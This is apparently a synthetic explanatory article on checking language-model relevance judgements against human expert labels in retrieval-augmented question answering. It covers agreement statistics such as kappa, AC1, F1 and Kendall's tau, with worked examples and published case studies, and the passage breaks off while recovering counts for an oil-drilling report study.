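# Validating language-model relevance judgements against human expert labels in retrieval-based question answering

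## Relevance labels and the experts who set the standard

In retrieval-based question answering, a computer system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then writes an answer from them. When a language model writes the answer, engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG suits questions about material the model did not learn in training, such as a firm's own reports or a body of regulations, and a reader can check the answer against the retrieved passages.

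The steps are much the same everywhere. Software cuts the documents into passages, often of a hundred to a few hundred words. A search component compares the question with each passage and returns the closest matches, perhaps five or fifteen. Some systems then filter out passages that look useless. The language model receives the question and the remaining passages and writes an answer.

To test whether the system works, someone has to decide which passages it should find. A relevance label records that decision, either as a yes/no mark or as a grade for how well a passage answers the question. With these labels, an evaluator can score the search step by counting how many of the returned passages are relevant and how many relevant passages the search missed. The filter also labels passages, but it acts on its labels immediately. Marking the finished answer is a similar task, because the marker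 must also distinguish text that answers the question from text that only discusses its subject.

Until recently, people did nearly all of this labelling, and it is slow. The best-known example is TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where assessors working for the US standards institute NIST judge the search results that research groups submit. A single TREC track (one task within the conference) usually takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), and somebody has to train and monitor them. It is far cheaper to get the labels by prompting a language model, called a model judge in this role. The standard check on a model judge is to compare its labels with expert labels, which come from a trained assessor or subject specialist and which the comparison treats as the truth. How much this comparison can prove depends on what the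 experts had to decide, who they were, and how well they agree with each other.

### Related, but not an answer

The TREC Deep Learning track, which tested search on short web queries, used a scale of four grades, and Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, give its wording. Take a query from the 2019 track that Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, examine closely, "is cdg airport in main paris", and four invented passages:

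| Grade | Meaning | Invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | The passage is about the query and contains the exact answer | "Charles de Gaulle Airport is not in central Paris. It lies about 25 kilometres north-east of the centre." |
| 2, highly relevant | The passage has some answer, but an unclear or buried one | A long history of the airport, with one clause about the half-hour train ride into the city |
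| 1, related | The passage seems related but does not answer the query | A guide to the airport's terminals and the airlines that use each |
| 0, irrelevant | The passage has nothing to do with the query | Instructions for mixing plaster of Paris |

Almost every person or machine will judge the plaster passage correctly. The guide to the terminals is harder to judge because it names the airport and uses the vocabulary of travel but doesn't give the airport's location. Search software that ranks passages by their similarity to the query may well put it near the top. A passage like this, on the right topic but without the answer, is a topical near miss.

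Some mistakes on this scale are more serious than others. Confusing grades 2 and 3, or 0 and 1, does not change whether the passage is judged to contain the answer. But a labeller who raises the guide to the terminals from 1 to 2 credits the search system with finding an answer it did not find, and a filter that makes the same mistake passes a useless passage to the writing model.

Passages that are on topic but don't answer the question are also common. Rahmani and colleagues built a test set of 4,423 labels from the 2023 track, in which assessors had given 1,233 passages grade 1 (on topic but no answer) and 1,185 passages grade 2 or 3. A judge that accepted every on-topic passage would find all the passages with an answer, but more than half of those it accepted would not have one.

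### Who the experts are

The word "expert" covers people in different positions. Only the person who asked the question knows for certain what they wanted. A subject specialist knows the field but has to guess what the asker wanted. A trained assessor, such as a TREC contractor, knows the labelling guidelines but may apply them to subjects well outside their own knowledge. Crowd workers do small labelling jobs online, usually for less money, and Rahmani and colleagues describe their labels as noisier and more prone to error than those of professionals. Clicks from ordinary search users can also serve as labels, which cost almost nothing to collect but have their own biases.

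Researchers have long asked whether one kind of assessor can substitute for another. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, sorted assessors into gold (task experts who had posed the question), silver (task experts who had not posed it) and bronze (neither). Agreement between the groups was low. Scoring search systems with each group's labels produced small but consistent changes in both the scores and the order of the systems.

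The conclusion about the bronze group is less clear because two versions of the paper's abstract are in circulation. According to the version on Microsoft's site, bronze assessors may not be able to replace experts, since the relative performance of the systems changes. According to the version in NIST's catalogue, which lists the paper under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they may be able to do so "with some caution". Gold assessors are preferred in both versions. The two differ mostly in tone, but only the NIST version could be cited in support of using bronze labels.

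### How far assessors disagree

The classic measurement of agreement between assessors comes from Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. It used two TREC collections of news articles in which one assessor had judged every document for a given topic. Two more assessors then judged a sample of those documents as relevant or not. Parry and colleagues, who describe the procedure in detail, put the overlap between assessors at around 0.4. This means that of the documents at least one of two assessors called relevant, both called roughly four in ten relevant.

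Despite such disagreement, the labels can still be used to compare search systems. Voorhees had three assessors per topic and combined their labels into many alternative sets, taking, for example, the first assessor's for one topic and the third's for the next. The ranking of the competing systems hardly changed from one set to another. Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how far two rankings put pairs of systems in the same order, was 0.89. This may be because a strict assessor is strict with every system, so all the scores fall together.

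Parry and colleagues repeated the exercise on the 2019 Deep Learning track, which had short passages, four grades and no written description of what the searcher wanted. Eight retrieval academics relabelled passages for 43 queries, with two people per query. Their agreement with the official labels was very low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.11 and 0.19 on four grades and only around 0.3 after the team merged the grades into two. The ranking of search systems was still stable, with a tau of 0.897, almost exactly the old figure, but systems that used large language models, or had learned from them, moved more than the rest.

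On the airport query, both relabellers required a distance or a travel time for a high grade, but they disagreed about lower grades. One would accept a passage about fares and other aspects of the journey as partly relevant, while the other wanted at least a statement of where the airport lies in relation to Paris. The first therefore rejected most of the passages for lack of travel details, and the second accepted them because they mentioned, in general terms, that the airport is near Paris. That is arguably enough for someone who only wants to know whether the airport is in the middle of the city. Another query asked which types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, result from cerebral palsy. One relabeller imagined the question coming from a patient's worried sibling and the other from a reader who already knew the medical terms, and their grades agreed little better than chance.

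These results are reassuring for ranking systems. They are much less reassuring for uses that depend on single labels, such as filtering, or for reporting that a system finds 80 per cent of the relevant passages, because errors that cancel out in a ranking still affect that percentage.

Disagreement among experts also changes what counts as a good result for a model judge. In *How to "train" a surgeon*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested software agents that answer questions about surgical images and can search a library of textbooks, guidelines, tutorial videos and case records. Two surgeons graded the usefulness of 50 searches by topic, fit with the query's constraints, and coverage. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 graded a larger sample with the same rubric. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two grades are close, was 0.460 between the two surgeons, 0.574 between GPT-5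 and one surgeon, and 0.539 between GPT-5 and the other.

The model may judge relevance better than the surgeons, but the figures fit equally well with a model whose strictness falls between theirs. If one surgeon is generous and the other strict, such a model will agree with each more than they agree with each other, whether or not it is right about any particular passage. Fifty lookups is also a small sample, and a gap of about 0.1 could shrink considerably with another fifty. Still, a score of 0.55 against a single surgeon is no sign of a poor judge, since a second surgeon scored lower.

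Another result from the same study points the other way. The search tool gives each item it returns a relevance score, and Zhang and colleagues measured how well that score separates relevant items from irrelevant ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.894 by GPT-5's labels and 0.817 by the surgeons'. The comparison is loose because the two sets of items differ in size, but the tool looked better when judged by GPT-5's labels.

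### An agreement figure belongs to a panel

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much a model's agreement with humans can vary when the human panels have less in common than two surgeons do. The data are 1,600 summaries of news articles, written by 16 systems, which three experts and five crowd workers had each rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one language model rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel separately. Depending on the quality rated, the model's correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers.

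Each crowd worker predicted the average of the other four rather well, at 0.61 to 0.63, so they were not clicking at random. The model's failure to match them was not due to its size either. Narayanan tried six sizes of the same model, the largest 64 times the smallest, and while average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, agreement with the crowd never got above about 0.05. The three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. The crowd's scores varied with the article being summarised and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so the workers were apparently responding to something real that had little to do with the quality of the system.

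This evidence is limited because the panels rated summaries rather than labelling passages for relevance, and the ratings come from a single dataset and a single family of models. The experts also had a second round in which they could see one another's first scores, while the crowd workers rated once and alone, so the panels differ in procedure as well as skill. Narayanan does not claim to know which of these differences caused the split, or that the experts are right. Still, the same model's scores on the same summaries correlate 0.55 with one panel and 0.04 with the other, so a reported correlation with humans cannot be interpreted without knowing who the humans were. Checking that a panel's members agree with one another does not solve this problem, because both panels passed that check.

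### What a specialist sees in a passage

Competent people who read the same passage disagree so steadily partly because knowledge of a field changes what counts as an answer. In *ClimRetrieve*, Schimanski, Ni and colleagues (2024) recorded three expert annotators as they searched 30 corporate sustainability reports for evidence on 16 yes/no questions about how companies adapt to climate change. The annotators graded each find from 1 to 3. Before they started, an annotator wrote down what information each question called for and which concepts it involved, and the group discussed the draft. They could revise it after each report, so even specialists had to work out what "relevant" meant as they went.

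Schimanski and colleagues then tested how much that understanding would help a search engine. They scored several engines on F1, which combines the share of returned passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages returned. One of the stronger engines scored 0.167 with the bare question as the query and 0.143 with the annotators' written definition in its place. The score rose, to 0.179, only with an explanation of the question that GPT-4 wrote from passages the annotators had already marked as relevant. That gain is small, and it overstates the method's benefit because the explanation drew on some of the passages the engine was meant to find. Still, the order of the results suggests that the specialists' idea of relevance was better reflected in the passages they marked than in the definitions they wrote. An expert's definition pasted into the prompt of a model judge will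 therefore probably convey only part of the expert's understanding.

*DIRAS*, a companion paper by Ni, Schimanski and colleagues (2024), gives an example of how a general reader and a specialist can disagree about relevance. The question asks what processes a company uses to identify and assess climate-related risks, and the passage describes an internationally certified management system for quality, environment, and health and safety. A general reader may well accept the passage because the system deals with environmental risks, which include climate. A specialist may consider it a topical near miss, because many environmental problems, such as water pollution, do not affect the climate, and the passage mentions the environment only in passing. Ni and colleagues think that a plain yes and a plain no would both be partly wrong, and they add that the verdict could depend on whether the report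 contains fifteen better passages or none.

Two annotators who work on language technology for climate topics labelled 660 question-passage pairs from other corporate climate reports, with a written definition of relevance available for each pair. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.683 across all labels, which is high for this kind of work, but 0.129 on the label "partially relevant" alone.

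## How agreement between a model and an expert is calculated

For yes/no labels, every measure of agreement between a model judge and an expert is calculated from four counts. In the invented example below, an expert and a model judge label the same 1,000 question-passage pairs. The expert finds 100 of them relevant, so the prevalence of relevant pairs is 10 per cent.

| | Expert: relevant | Expert: not relevant | Total |
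|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: relevant | 90 true positives (TP) | 80 false positives (FP) | 170 |
| Judge: not relevant | 10 false negatives (FN) | 820 true negatives (TN) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge accepts 90 of the 100 relevant passages, but also 80 that the expert rejects. If the passages came from a search engine, most of those 80 would probably be on the question's topic but not answer it.

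| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of pairs on which the two labels match | (90 + 820) / 1,000 | 0.91 |
| Judge precision: share of the judge's accepted pairs that the expert also accepts | 90 / 170 | 0.53 |
| Judge recall, or sensitivity: share of the expert's accepted pairs that the judge also accepts | 90 / 100 | 0.90 |
| Specificity: share of the expert's rejected pairs that the judge also rejects | 820 / 900 | 0.91 |
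| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 80 + 10) | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa: agreement beyond chance | (0.91 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) | 0.62 |
| Gwet's AC1: the same, with a different estimate of chance | (0.91 − 0.234) / (1 − 0.234) | 0.88 |

This judge is 91 per cent accurate, but it is wrong about nearly half of the passages it accepts. Accuracy is of little use here because a program that rejected every passage unread would be 90 per cent accurate.

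Kappa subtracts chance agreement, so the program that rejects everything gets exactly 0. The judge accepts 17 per cent of the pairs and the expert 10 per cent. If they labelled independently at those rates, both would accept 1.7 per cent of pairs (0.17 × 0.10) and both would reject 74.7 per cent (0.83 × 0.90), so they would agree on 76.4 per cent by chance. Their actual agreement is 14.6 points higher, out of a possible 23.6, which gives a kappa of 0.62.

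AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, calculates chance agreement from the average of the two acceptance rates. Here that average is 0.135, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.135 × 0.865, or 0.234. This chance term can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes dominant, so AC1 stays close to plain accuracy when nearly all labels are the same. This property is attractive, but it is also dangerous because the program that rejects everything has an AC1 of 0.89, slightly higher than that of the judge that finds nine in ten of the relevant passages.

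### The same judge at a different prevalence

Suppose now that the judge's recall and specificity stay fixed, so that it treats relevant and irrelevant passages exactly as before, while the mix of passages changes. Precision then follows from the prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For 1,000 pairs, with counts rounded to whole pairs:

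| Prevalence | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 1 | 902 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 90 | 80 | 10 | 820 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 450 | 44 | 50 | 456 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Precision rises tenfold and kappa more than fivefold, although the judge is the same. Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch. On this scale, as given in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, agreement is slight up to 0.20, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect from 0.81. The same judge's agreement with the expert therefore falls into all three of these bands. Landis and Koch admitted that the bands were arbitrary. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological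 studies*, the scale does not suit AC1, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

Researchers often make half the passages in a validation set relevant so that they have enough relevant examples to study. A judge that reaches a precision of 0.91 on such a set may be right about only half the passages it accepts when it filters real search results, if few of those results are relevant.

One response is to use a measure that prevalence does not affect. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, or its close relative balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. The invented judge has a J of 0.81 in every row. J also has a direct meaning for someone who compares two search systems by the share of their passages that the judge accepts:

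share accepted = (1 − specificity) + J × true share relevant

If 10 per cent of the passages one system returns are relevant, and 20 per cent of those another returns, the judge accepts 17 per cent and 25 per cent. The true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to about 8, in proportion to J. An evaluator can correct for this with a small sample of expert labels.

J alone is not enough to assess a filter. In the 1 per cent row it is still 0.81, although more than nine out of ten accepted passages are irrelevant. The assumption behind J is also unreliable, because specificity depends on which irrelevant passages are in the test. If 200 of the 900 irrelevant passages are topical near misses and all 80 false positives are among them, specificity is 0.60 on the near misses and 1.00 on the rest. A better search engine would return fewer off-topic passages, so the judge's overall specificity would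 fall.

### True negatives, F1 and kappa

In the same split, removing the 700 passages that have nothing to do with the question reduces the true negatives from 820 to 120 and leaves the other counts unchanged. Accuracy drops from 0.91 to 0.70 and kappa from 0.62 to 0.43. Precision, recall and F1 stay the same because they don't use true negatives. An evaluator can therefore raise the judge's accuracy, specificity and kappa by adding obviously irrelevant passages to a test, even if the judge gets no better at handling near misses.

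F1 and kappa are more closely related than their definitions suggest. In counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FN)(FN + TN) + (FP + TN)(TP + FP)]

Kappa approaches F1 as TN grows and the other three counts stay fixed. The only part of kappa's numerator that grows is 2TP × TN. In the denominator, TN multiplies (TP + FN) and (TP + FP), which add up to 2TP + FP + FN. When TN is very large, the terms without TN become negligible and TN cancels, leaving 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is F1. In the invented example, F1 is 0.67, and kappa rises from 0.39 with 100 true negatives to 0.62 with 820 and 0.66 with 8,200.

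Kappa approaches F1 as the number of true negatives grows. Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed this out in 2005 for cases where nobody can count the true negatives, such as the web pages that two searches both failed to return. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates it on a standard data set with 227 true positives and 81 disagreements. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 true negatives and rises towards 0.849 as Evans adds more, while F1 stays at 0.849.

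Kappa can approach F1 on the same counts but never exceed it, so comparing one with the other is unfair. *Automated ancillary cancer history classification for mesothelioma patients from free-text clinical reports* tested whether a program performed as well as people by comparing the program's F1 with the average kappa between annotators, which favours the program.

F1 alone cannot distinguish a judge that accepts too many near misses from one that overlooks good answers, because false positives and false negatives enter it only as a sum. If the judge and the expert exchange roles, false positives become false negatives and vice versa, so precision and recall swap values. The hypothetical judge would then have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.53, but its F1 would stay at 0.67. This symmetry is useful when neither rater's labels can be treated as the truth.

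Papers also differ in which F1 they report. The figure of 0.67 is F1 on the relevant class. F1 on the "not relevant" class is 2 × 820 / (2 × 820 + 80 + 10), or 0.95. Macro-F1, the mean of the two, is 0.81. Averaging makes sense when all classes matter equally, as in *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts*, which took the mean of F1 over the panels to which an abstract could belong. With relevance labels, it combines a class that is hard to identify with one that is easy, so the program that rejects everything has a macro-F1 of 0.47 despite an F1 of 0 on the relevant class.

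### When nearly every label is the same

When nearly all labels fall into one category, kappa can be close to zero even if two raters agree on almost every item. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Relevance similarity* (2005) reports this effect among people judging medical documents, where kappa between pairs of evaluators in one group ranged from 0.807 down to −0.001 despite high agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes kappa as biased under such conditions and argues for AC1. Two validations from 2026, however, suggest that the low kappa is often the more useful warning.

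*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a package for testing RAG systems that uses the language model GPT-4o mini as a judge. The paper compares the model's judgements with those of two human annotators on 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. One task was to decide whether the retrieved passages supported each statement in a generated answer. For the 175 statements in answers about the policy brief, the judge agreed with the annotators 93.1 per cent of the time on average. AC1 was 0.926, but kappa was −0.010.

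Rehman and colleagues call the agreement very strong. They attribute the low kappa to the small number of unsupported statements, and add that the judge and the annotators rarely agreed on these. Only one set of counts fits the published figures. In it, one annotator marked 7 statements as unsupported, and the other marked the same 7 and 8 more. The judge marked one statement, which neither annotator had marked. AC1 was therefore 0.926 even though the judge missed every unsupported statement that either annotator found, and finding such statements is the purpose of the check.

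A high kappa on such data can be just as fragile. On the same document, the judge also decided whether the retrieved passages supported each of 38 statements in the reference answers. Agreement was 98.7 per cent, AC1 was 0.986 and kappa was 0.827. One annotator had marked one statement as unsupported and the other had marked two, so the high kappa depends on one or two decisions.

The judge's labels for the retrieved passages are better evidence than its labels for statements, which carried little information. It marked 450 passages as useful or not for answering the question, and both labels were common. Agreement was 81 to 88 per cent, lower than for statements, which makes the judge look worse at judging passages. However, kappa was 0.59 to 0.72, and AC1 was a little higher. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.89 to 0.93 with each other.

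Fris, Tao and colleagues (*SciToT*, 2026) had two people and a language model grade 100 artificial search requests written to resemble a researcher's vague memory of a particular paper. When grading whether a request was well formed, the two people gave the top grade 94.5 per cent of the time, and kappa between them was −0.034. These figures imply that one person marked down two requests and the other marked down nine different ones. They agreed on 89 of the 100 requests, but never agreed that a request was badly formed.

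On relevance to the paper, the model's kappa was 0.421 with the first person and 0.302 with the second, while the two people's kappa with each other was 0.210. Fris and colleagues conclude that the model was better aligned with the people than they were with each other. That conclusion rests on very small counts, since the model marked down only three requests and each person also marked down two of those three. If the first person had not marked down one of those two, the kappa of 0.421 would have been about 0.22.

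### Grades, and what happens when they are merged

Plain kappa treats a confusion of grades 2 and 3 as just as bad as a confusion of 0 and 3. In the common linear version of weighted kappa, the partial credit for two grades is

credit = 1 − (difference between the two grades) / (number of grades − 1)

so on a scale of 0 to 3 a difference of one grade earns two-thirds of full credit, a difference of two earns one-third and a difference of three earns nothing. The formula for kappa then uses average credit, observed and expected by chance, in place of agreement. This suits scales whose steps are equally important. On the TREC scale they aren't, and a judge that makes the serious mistake of promoting a near miss from 1 to 2 still gets two-thirds of the credit.

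Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, can be calculated when some labels are missing, and can weight large differences more heavily than small ones. It estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all raters, whereas kappa uses each rater's own acceptance rate. For the invented table, alpha is 0.61, almost the same as kappa. The two values differ more when one rater accepts far more than the other.

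In LLMJudge, a 2024 challenge, eight teams and the organisers used language models to produce 42 sets of labels. In one set, 2,645 of the 4,423 test passages have grade 2 or 3, compared with 1,185 in the TREC assessors' labels. With the grades merged into yes and no, Rahmani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.270 for this set but an alpha of only 0.189. For another set, in which 1,216 passages have grade 2 or 3, both figures are 0.302. A clear gap between kappa and alpha therefore suggests that the judge is much more lenient or much stricter than the expert.

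Merging grades usually raises kappa, because disagreements within a merged group no longer count. This also happens between human annotators. In *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web*, three annotators could not consistently separate "probably" from "possibly" reliable pages. Reducing the five classes to three raised kappa in all nine comparisons, in one case from 0.30 to 0.44.

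In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) report the effect for a more elaborate model judge. They had OpenAI's o1 explain a sample of expert labels, turned the explanations into a rubric covering intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness, and had Llama models grade passages with it. The table compares their results with two of the LLMJudge sets. One comes from GPT-4o with UMBRELA, an open tool that prompts a language model for relevance labels, and the other from the much smaller Llama 3 8B with a similar prompt.

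| Kappa with TREC assessors | Four grades | 0 against 1–3 | 0–1 against 2–3 | 0–2 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA with GPT-4o (Rahmani and colleagues) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B (Rahmani and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Rubric, 2019 track (Dewan and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Rubric, 2020 track (Dewan and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
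| Rubric, LLMJudge data (Dewan and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the first two, because the label counts that Dewan and colleagues report match the challenge's development data more closely than its test data.

Separating grade 0 from the rest raised kappa in all 42 LLMJudge sets, and separating grades 0–1 from 2–3 raised it in 40. Separating grade 3 from the rest lowered it in 20. The table shows a kappa of 0 for this last split because Llama 3 8B never gave a 3, and a rater who uses only one label has a kappa of 0. Merging grades can lower kappa for other reasons too. When Dewan and colleagues tested labels for usefulness instead of relevance, separating grade 0 from the rest lowered kappa from 0.119 to 0.079 on one of two datasets.

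The same labels may thus give a kappa of 0.42 on merged grades and 0.29 on all four grades, so readers comparing papers need to check which grades each kappa is based on. For question answering, the boundary between grades 1 and 2 matters most, and none of the 42 sets had a kappa above 0.43 at that boundary.

### From labels to rankings

Many evaluators care less about single labels than about which search system is best. They use the model's labels to score each system, usually with nDCG, and compare the resulting ranking of systems with the ranking based on expert labels.

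nDCG is calculated by dividing the grade of each passage in a system's list by log₂(position + 1), adding up the results, and dividing the total by the score of the best possible order. The first passage counts in full, the second is divided by 1.58, the third by 2 and the fourth by 2.32. Some versions give larger rewards for high grades. If a system returns four passages with expert grades 1, 3, 0 and 2, and no others exist, its total is 1 + 1.89 + 0 + 0.86 = 3.75. The ideal order 3, 2, 1, 0 scores 4.76, so nDCG is 0.79. If a model judge raises the first passage's grade from 1 to 2, nDCG becomes 0.90, and the system looks clearly better than it is. Evaluators often count only the first ten results, written nDCG@10, and average the scores over all questions.

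Kendall's tau then compares the two orders:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, the share of system pairs that the two rankings order differently is (1 − tau) / 2. A tau of 0.90 means that 5 per cent of pairs are swapped, or about 22 of the 435 pairs among 30 systems. Tau gives a swap between the two best systems the same weight as one between the two worst.

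As with human assessors, tau can be high when agreement on labels is poor. Over the 42 LLMJudge sets, kappa on four grades ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, while tau stayed between 0.83 and 0.95. Two sets show how weakly kappa and tau are related. One is the UMBRELA set from the table above, which had the highest kappa. The other is the lenient set with 2,645 accepted passages, in which Llama 3 8B graded each passage on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit before choosing a final grade. Rahmani and colleagues do not report precision and recall, but both can be calculated from the published label counts and kappas.

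| | UMBRELA with GPT-4o | Four criteria with Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages accepted (assessors: 1,185) | 857 | 2,645 |
| Kappa, 0–1 against 2–3 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Judge precision | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Judge recall | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The two judges have the same F1, but the UMBRELA judge has a higher kappa and the lenient judge has a higher tau, the second-highest in the challenge. According to the assessors, about six in ten of the passages that the lenient judge accepts contain no answer. This may be partly because two of its four criteria, topicality and contextual fit, give credit for being about the right subject. Its leniency does little harm to the ranking, presumably for the same reason that an assessor's strictness does little. If the judges were used to filter passages for a writing model, the lenient judge would pass on mostly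 useless text, and the UMBRELA judge would discard more than half of the passages that contain an answer.

### Comparing the judge with people

A model's agreement score is more informative alongside the agreement that people achieve on the same task, provided both are measured against the same target. Often, though, the model is compared with a majority vote or an average of several people's labels, while the people are compared with one another.

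A pooled label is easier to match than a single annotator's label because individual errors tend to cancel out. Suppose three annotators and a model judge each assign the correct yes/no label 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The judge matches any single annotator 82 per cent of the time. The annotators' majority vote is correct 97 per cent of the time, and the judge matches it 88 per cent of the time. The judge therefore seems more accurate than the annotators, who match each other only 82 per cent of the time, although all four are equally accurate.

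Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, compared a model's agreement with the majority label and with individual annotators in a search task that matches captions with pictures. OpenAI's o3 model had a kappa of 0.65 with the majority of three annotators and 0.57 to 0.61 with the annotators individually. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.64 to 0.68. The model therefore agreed with individual annotators slightly but consistently less than they agreed with each other, a shortfall that was not visible in the comparison with the majority.

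Another way to make the comparison fair is to score a person the same way as the model. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) leave out each human rater in turn and compare that rater with the median of the others. On 124 pieces of computer code that nine students had rated for readability, the model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median rating. The students had an alpha of 0.23 among themselves, so the model appeared to do better. But when a left-out student was compared with the median of the other eight, the alpha was 0.40, higher than the model's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored only 0.17 to 0.19, significantly below the students.

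He and colleagues also found that looking separately at the hardest items can exaggerate how well a model compares with human raters. When three raters had each given a code summary a different content score, agreement among them was naturally close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median score was 0.41 to 0.45. They then had one human rater act as the judge, and called a summary contested if the other two raters disagreed about it. The human judge's agreement was higher than that of the other two by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo's, tested in the same way, was higher by only 0.26 and 0.30. Selecting items because certain raters disagree about them lowers those raters' agreement relative to that of anyone who took no part in the selection. The same would happen in a relevance study that used disagreement among its own assessors to pick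 out borderline passages.

### What a validation should report

Researchers can avoid most of the problems above by publishing the full table of judge grades against expert grades. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they need, merge grades at the cutoff that matters to them, and see how many passages a coefficient depends on. The table should show separately how many grade 1 passages the judge accepted, because these are on topic but don't answer the question.

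Researchers should also report how they chose the passages. A random sample of the search system's results gives a precision that will hold in actual use. A balanced or padded sample does so only if the researchers reweight it to match the real prevalence. They should also report how many people labelled each passage, and give the judge's agreement with each person alongside the agreement between people on the same passages.

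Every agreement figure needs an interval, calculated by resampling whole questions, because labels for the same question tend to be right or wrong together. When Beňová and colleagues checked o3 on a second collection, they had 705 labels but only 24 queries. Kappa was 0.66 with an interval from 0.53 to 0.76, and F1 was 0.73 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.81. They also reported that, on the first collection, o3 returned no usable label in 1 to 4 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 7 to 14 per cent. Many papers omit this information, but dropping such cases without reporting them can make a model look better than it is if they are the difficult ones.

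The figures to report first depend on how the judge will be used. If it will filter passages, they are its precision and recall, measured at the proportion of relevant passages found in real use. The comparison of a model with two drilling specialists, which comes next, is an example. Estimating how many relevant passages a system returns requires the judge's recall and specificity. Someone who only wants to rank systems can rely mainly on tau, as long as nobody then quotes the judge's labels as facts about individual passages.

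## Oil-drilling reports: high recall and low precision against two experts

Daily drilling reports describe the operations, equipment, rock and any problems on each day that an oil well is drilled. Engineers later search these reports for past problems. A report can mention the right equipment and procedure without recording the problem the engineer is looking for, so a search can easily return reports that are on topic but not relevant.

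In *Analysis of Automated Document Relevance Annotation for Information Retrieval*, Correia, Bell and colleagues (2025), from São Paulo State University and the oil company Petrobras, tested model judges on oil-drilling reports. They pooled the top results of several search systems for 47 queries. Two experts independently labelled the same 5,066 query-report pairs on a four-grade scale, from 0 (irrelevant) through 1 (marginal) to 3 (highly relevant). Some grades were rare, so the team merged 1, 2 and 3 into one "relevant" class. Without resolving the experts' disagreements, they treated the first expert's labels as the truth and scored both the second expert and the models against those labels.

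OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini each labelled the pairs with two prompts. The generic prompt only defined the four grades. The domain prompt gave the model the role of an experienced well engineer. It also described the kinds of thing that drilling reports mention, such as components, procedures and incidents, and listed the ones that another program had found in the query and the report.

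The team also trained more than 120 versions of a conventional classifier on the first expert's labels. The best one turns the query and the report each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, multiplies the two lists element by element, and feeds the result to a small neural network.

| Compared with the first expert | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 0.867 | 0.730 | 0.793 |
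| GPT-4o, generic prompt | 0.413 | 0.915 | 0.569 |
| GPT-4o, domain prompt | 0.522 | 0.940 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic prompt | 0.494 | 0.877 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o mini, domain prompt | 0.407 | 0.983 | 0.575 |
| Trained classifier | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

The models find more of the reports the first expert judged relevant than the second expert does, but the first expert disagrees with about half or more of the models' acceptances. When the second expert accepts a report, the first agrees 87 per cent of the time.

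### Recovering the missing counts

Correia and colleagues do not publish the table of counts behind these figures, or the share of pairs that the first expert found relevant. Readers can calculate both from the second expert's results and the kappa between the two experts, which the paper gives as 0.695.

Call the unknown prevalence p. The share of all pairs that both experts accept is recall × p, and the share that the second expert accepts is

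q = recall × p / precision

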